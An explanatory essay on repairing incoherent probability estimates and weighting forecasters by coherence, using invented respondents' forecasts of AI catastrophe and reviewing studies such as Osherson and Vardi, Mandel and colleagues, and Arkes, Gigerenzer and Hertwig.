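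Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, tested a procedure for repairing incoherent estimates on undergraduates' estimates of the chances of various weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but the procedure found coherent probabilities close to their answers. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, considered a panel of experts who judge different but overlapping events, so their combined answers will probably be contradictory. Their method, described in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, chooses the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest sum of squared changes from the experts' answers.

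Missing answers are another problem for a panel. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) points out that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. In the XPT, for example, participants didn't have to answer every question.

A person's answers can be pictured as a point on a graph. Mara gave 10% to extinction and 80% to no extinction, so her answers are at (10, 80). The coherent pairs lie on the line where the two numbers sum to 100, and the nearest point on that line is (15, 85). With more questions, the graph has more dimensions. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, describe the region of coherent answers as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents or holes. Any point outside such a shape has exactly one nearest point in it.

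### Why some coherent set always scores better

A theorem gives a reason to repair contradictory estimates, but it depends on how people score forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a person minimizes her expected penalty only by stating her real belief.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, if she reports 60%, and 0.2425 if she reports 65%. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. Her expected penalty would fall from 0.48 to 0.47 if she reported 65% instead of 60%, and would keep falling until she reported 100%.

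More formally, let *s*(1, *x*) be the penalty for stating *x* when the event happens and *s*(0, *x*) the penalty when it doesn't. The rule is proper if, for every belief *p*, the expected penalty

*p* × *s*(1, *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *s*(0, *x*)

is lowest at *x* = *p* and nowhere else. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, also require that the penalty change smoothly, without jumps, as *x* changes.

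They prove that for any such rule, and for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty however events turn out. No other set of forecasts always has a lower penalty than a coherent set. De Finetti had worked with the squared penalty of the Brier score, and Lindley had extended his result to many other rules, though with a transformation that made it harder to interpret. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the conclusion holds under much weaker conditions, including for some rules that don't simply add up the penalties for separate events.

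The proof is easiest to follow for the Brier score. Each possible outcome is a corner of the graph, such as (0, 100) for no extinction, and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that comes true. The coherent region contains all these corners and everything between them. Moving from an outside point to the nearest point of the region therefore brings the forecast closer to every corner, and the penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with another measure of the distance between two forecasts, and a similar inequality holds.

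The theorem compares a person's answers with one specific repair of them. It doesn't imply that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones, or that every way of removing a contradiction helps. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model remove all the contradictions from a set of forecasts, the Brier score got slightly worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover coherent sets chosen in other ways.

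### One set of answers, several repairs

Jonas, another invented respondent, divides the future up to 2100 into four possibilities, exactly one of which will happen. He puts 6% on an AI catastrophe through misuse, 8% on one through loss of control, 2% on one by any other route, and 94% on no AI catastrophe. His four answers sum to 110%. His total risk is 16% if we add the three routes, but 6% if we subtract his last answer from 100%.

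Osherson and Vardi's method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the answers. Subtracting 2.5 points from each of the four answers would bring their total from 110% to 100%, but it would leave "other routes" at −0.5%. That answer is therefore set to zero, and the other three, which still sum to 108%, lose 2.67 points each. Proportional scaling divides every answer by 1.1. A third method lowers all four answers by the same amount in log-odds until they sum to 100%.

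| Possibility | Jonas's answer | Least squares | Equal shift in log-odds | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Other routes | 2% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| No AI catastrophe | 94% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 85.5% |
| Total risk | 6% or 16% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

All three repaired sets are coherent, apart from rounding, but one set's total is two-thirds higher than another's. The Brier penalties show how far the theorem's guarantee extends here.

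| What happens | Jonas's answers | Least squares | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Misuse | 1.774 | 1.771 | 1.630 |
| Loss of control | 1.734 | 1.731 | 1.593 |
| Other routes | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.702 |

Least squares beats the original answers in every row, though usually only slightly. Scaling does much better if a catastrophe happens but more than doubles the penalty if none does, so Jonas has no guarantee that scaling will improve his Brier score.

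Jonas would have a guarantee under a different proper rule. Suppose the penalty for each answer is the stated probability, minus its natural logarithm if the event happens. Scaling then lowers his total penalty by about 0.005 in all four cases. The shift in log-odds has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score. Jonas can't use the theorem to choose between the repairs, because each one is the best choice for some proper rule.

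### Why the choice matters most for small probabilities

Least squares treats a two-point change as equally large anywhere on the scale, even though it barely alters an answer of 94% and reduces an answer of 2% to zero. Scaling removes the same fraction from each answer, so the largest answer loses the most points. Jonas's largest answer is his estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which loses 8.5 of the 10 surplus points.

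Least squares and scaling nearly agree when the probabilities are middling. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of four exclusive possibilities with answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. Least squares changes these to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, while scaling gives 16.7%, 25%, 33.3% and 25%, so the results differ by less than two percentage points for every answer.

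These methods can give very different results for probabilities near zero. A skeptic might put extinction at one in a million and no extinction at 99%, having rounded the second answer. Least squares splits the missing percentage point equally between the two answers, which raises extinction to 0.5%, or one in 200. The log-odds method gives about one in 10,000. Scaling gives about one in 990,000, which is probably what the skeptic meant.

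*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* also gives least squares a statistical interpretation. The method finds the most likely coherent beliefs if each answer contains a random error of the same typical size. That assumption is doubtful for someone who says 2% and 94%, and even more doubtful for the skeptic, whose estimate of one in a million can't be a percentage point too high.

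The error may not be random. Perhaps listing three routes made Jonas imagine each of them too vividly, as support theory predicts. His 94% would then be his best answer, and his total risk would be 6%. Or perhaps he thought only of human extinction when he gave the 94%, in which case 16% is closer to his view. All three automatic repairs give a total between these two figures because they spread the correction over every answer. Asking Jonas might quickly show which answer he got wrong.

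Least squares can also reduce a small probability to zero. It did this to the chance Jonas gave other routes, and conditionalization could never raise it again. Repairs in log-odds and by scaling never turn a positive estimate into zero.

Conditional answers are harder to repair. For Mara's answers to be coherent, her 80% for superhuman AI multiplied by her 20% for extinction given superhuman AI would have to equal her 10% for both. Because this rule involves multiplication, the coherent sets of answers form a curved surface, and an incoherent set may have more than one nearest point on it. The usual guarantee that repair improves the score applies to rules that involve only addition and subtraction. Collins, Mandel and colleagues say in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that, to their knowledge, they were the first to coherentize conditional answers.

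### Weighting people by how little they contradict themselves

The size of the correction is also a measure of incoherence, and researchers can use it to decide how much each person counts in a group average. Coherence weighting takes four steps:

1. Ask everyone at least two logically related questions.
2. Coherentize each person's answers and record the distance between the original and repaired sets.
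3. Turn that distance into a weight, so that a larger distance gives a lower weight.
4. Average the repaired answers using those weights.

Mandel and colleagues calculate the weight as

weight = e^(−*β* × distance)

where *β* controls how severely the method punishes contradictions. At *β* = 0 everyone counts equally. They chose *β* = 5, which gives full weight to a perfectly coherent person. Someone who answers 50% to each of four exclusive possibilities is at a distance of 0.5 and gets a weight of only 0.08.

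Jonas's distance is 0.05, so his weight is 0.78 at *β* = 5. Suppose the only other respondent is Priya, whose coherent answers put the total risk at 2%. Weighting her 2% and Jonas's repaired 8.7% equally gives an average of 5.3%. Coherence weighting lowers the average to 4.9% at *β* = 5, and to almost exactly Priya's 2% at *β* = 100.

Wang and colleagues used an exponential weight of this kind. Other researchers have tried different formulas. One compares each person's distance with that of the least coherent member, who always gets zero weight. Another uses only people's ranks, so the second most coherent person gets the same weight whether she is slightly or much less coherent than the first.

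The order of repairing and averaging can also affect the result. Suppose Mara gives 10% to extinction and 80% to no extinction, and a second person gives 40% and 80%. Scaling each pair before averaging puts extinction at 22.2%, while averaging first puts it at 23.8%. With least squares, both orders give 22.5%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) examines when the two orders agree and compares them with methods that repair and combine estimates in a single step.

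### Tests on questions with known answers

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) reports the largest test, which combined nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Making the estimates coherent produced significantly more accurate combined forecasts when people were weighted by their likely credibility than when they were not. But all the questions concerned one election, so the test provides much less independent evidence than the number of estimates suggests.

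Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, ran a smaller but more controlled test on 58 psychology undergraduates. The students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether he was not, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. Thirty students saw the related statements separated by all the other topics, and 28 saw them together. Adjusting the estimates to make them coherent improved accuracy, and weighting them by coherence improved it further.

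Collins and colleagues reanalyzed these data by simulating groups of up to 100 people. Coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. This figure probably overstates the benefit. It was the best result from many combinations of formula, severity and group size, and the simulated groups of 100 repeatedly drew the same 30 students. The analysis also measured error as the plain difference between the answer and the truth, which isn't a proper score for true-or-false statements and rewards extreme answers. At high values of *β*, the method often favored people who were both coherent and certain.

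The gains were larger when the related statements were far apart. Collins and colleagues suggest that a student who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers an hour apart without trying, while a student who is guessing will have forgotten her earlier number. If the statements appear together, the guesser can see how they relate and make her answers match. Placing related questions side by side in a survey will therefore produce more coherent answers, but their coherence will be a weaker sign of knowledge.

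Weighting a student's answers on one topic by her coherence on the other 59 helped much less, and gave almost no reliable improvement when related statements appeared together. Coherence in these data was mostly a sign that a student knew the particular answer, not that she was a good judge in general. A high score on the risk-perception consistency test would therefore be little reason to give someone's estimate of AI catastrophe extra weight.

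Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed experiments in which 2,858 participants worked out the probability that a turtle belonged to one of two species from information about its genes. Everyone had enough information to calculate the right answers. Coherence weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. In these experiments, coherence on one set of calculations did help predict accuracy on another, since both required the same reasoning.

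Four participants answered 50% to everything, so their answers were coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. Larger simulated groups were more likely to include one of these participants, who could dominate the result under severe weighting. Accuracy therefore got slightly worse as some groups grew beyond about 25 people. The 2013 researchers had left statements and their negations out of their best measure of coherence for the same reason, since a student who knows nothing can be coherent by answering 50% to both.

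*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019, cited in Collins et al.) combined coherence weighting with two kinds of question. Some asked for a probability directly, while others asked people to compare events, for example by judging how many times more likely one is than another. Earlier work had found an advantage for probabilities derived from such comparisons. The method might suit rare catastrophes, since people may find it easier to say that misuse is three times as likely as an accident than to choose between 0.1% and 0.3%.

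### Intelligence analysts and random numbers

Mandel and colleagues tested both methods on 50 British intelligence analysts, whose job includes judging probabilities. The analysts read a description of a detained man and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The researchers used this information to calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

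Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach to reduce bias. Their four probabilities added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for those who used no prescribed technique. When asked only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, both groups gave probabilities that added up to nearly 100%, as support theory predicts for two possibilities.

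| Treatment of the answers | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 23 |
| Each analyst's answers coherentized by least squares | 15 |
| Each analyst's answers scaled proportionally | 13 |
| Coherentized answers averaged over all 50 analysts | 9 |

Coherentizing reduced the error by 35%, and averaging brought the total reduction to 61%. But weighting the average by coherence worked slightly worse than giving everyone equal weight. Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherentizing had already provided most of the benefit. The task supplied all the relevant information, so coherence couldn't be used to identify who knew more.

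They also tried the same repair on random numbers. Coherentizing four random probabilities reduced their average error from 33 points to 21, or by 36%. So much of the analysts' improvement came from forcing four inflated numbers to sum to 100%, which reduces error whether or not the numbers contain any knowledge. The analysts' answers did contain some knowledge, because averaging the answers of more analysts ranked the four tribes more accurately, while averaging more sets of random numbers did not.

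These results are weak evidence about which repair works best for rare events. Even the least likely tribe had a probability of 8%, and the comparison in which scaling beat least squares used a single set of four correct answers. Another set could reverse the ranking.

### Whether incoherence is costly

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, challenge the assumption behind all this work that contradictory beliefs and preferences harm people. They searched 107 articles and found no study in which someone exploited a person with circular preferences by repeatedly charging her to swap one option for another. Of the 1,036 articles they found on people who reverse their preferences depending on how a researcher asks, only four tested whether the reversals led to losses, and in those experiments people quickly learned to avoid most of the losses. In one, the rate of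 reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples they might have missed. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rule about combined events. That study and Tversky and Kahneman's bets for real money were the closest they could find to a demonstration that incoherence does harm.

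They also argue that coherence and accuracy are separate. Someone who gives a 99.9% probability that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% probability that it doesn't contradicts herself, but she is far closer to the truth than someone who coherently answers 1% and 99%. They cite an estimate that about 330,000 South Africans died because their government delayed treatment, acting on a similar false belief.

The most direct evidence comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They used Bayes' rule to check whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another, and compared them with the medical evidence to check their accuracy. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. With only 125 people, though, the true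 correlation could easily be as high as about 0.15.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence that contradictions harm people doesn't show that they are harmless, since most researchers never looked for harm. Most of their searches concerned preferences, such as choices between lotteries, rather than probabilities. The finding that people learn to avoid harmful contradictions gives little reassurance about estimates of AI catastrophe, because nobody gets repeated feedback on them.

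Collins and colleagues dispute the older research that found no link between coherence and accuracy. They argue that those studies had too few participants and measured the two in incompatible ways, so that errors in opposite directions added up for accuracy but canceled out for coherence. Later studies, including one on baseball predictions, did find correlations, and superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

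The dispute is partly about two different comparisons. The dominance theorem compares one person's answers before and after a repair, so it would hold even if the most coherent people in a survey were the least accurate. Coherence weighting compares different people, and it depends on a correlation between coherence and accuracy that Berg and colleagues did not find. Jonas can therefore have good reason to repair his own answers even if the coherence of Priya's answers is no reason to trust her more.

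### What would carry over to AI catastrophe

No one seems to have published coherentized or coherence-weighted estimates of AI catastrophe, though a brief search could have missed an example. The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants came closest, but the participants revised their contradictory answers themselves. Any claim that these methods would make estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate is therefore an extrapolation from studies of turtles, elections and trivia.

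The extrapolation is weakest for coherence weighting. Collins and colleagues give two reasons why it works. In tasks like the turtle task, people reach the right answer by applying the rules of probability to information they already have. In tasks like the moon task, coherence helps identify people who know the answer, because true answers never contradict each other. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so coherence can't identify people who do. It could still help identify people who reason correctly from their premises, but those premises might be wrong.

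The usual formula would also favor people with low estimates. Suppose a skeptic gives extinction a 0.1% chance by 2050 and a 0.01% chance by 2100. Her first estimate is ten times her second, but the two are so close to the nearest coherent pair that at *β* = 5 she keeps 99.7% of her weight. A worried researcher who answers 50% by 2050 and 40% by 2100 contradicts himself by much less in relative terms, yet he keeps only 70% of his weight. The weighting would lower the group's average even if the skeptic were the more careless of the two. Measuring distance in log-odds would reduce this bias, but log-odds are undefined for anyone who answered 0.

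Coherence weighting gives full weight to a forecaster who assigns 0% to every catastrophe at every date and 100% to no catastrophe, because her answers never contradict each other. Several XPT forecasts of extinction from AI were exactly 0%. Adding questions doesn't identify her, or someone who answers 10% for every period and definition. The XPT's 59 questions form 1,711 pairs, and a careful person who thinks about each question separately is more likely to contradict herself than someone who repeats a single number.

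Another way to choose weights without waiting for outcomes is to ask people to predict what other forecasters will say. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post about a test of forecasting skill from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores on these predictions identify good forecasters almost as well as their actual results do. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues developed the test to find skilled forecasters without running a large tournament. But the crowd may be badly wrong about AI catastrophe, so skill at predicting its views may not help anyone estimate the risk.

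Repairing one person's contradictory answers needs fewer assumptions, because it doesn't require anyone to be an expert. It is most useful when the answers will be used in a calculation, such as comparing the benefit of reducing misuse with that of preventing a loss of control. A researcher can first show Jonas that his numbers sum to 110% and let him decide which to change. If he is no longer available, the researcher can publish the original answers beside the repaired ones and name the method. Otherwise readers could mistake 8.7% or 14.5% for Jonas's own estimates.
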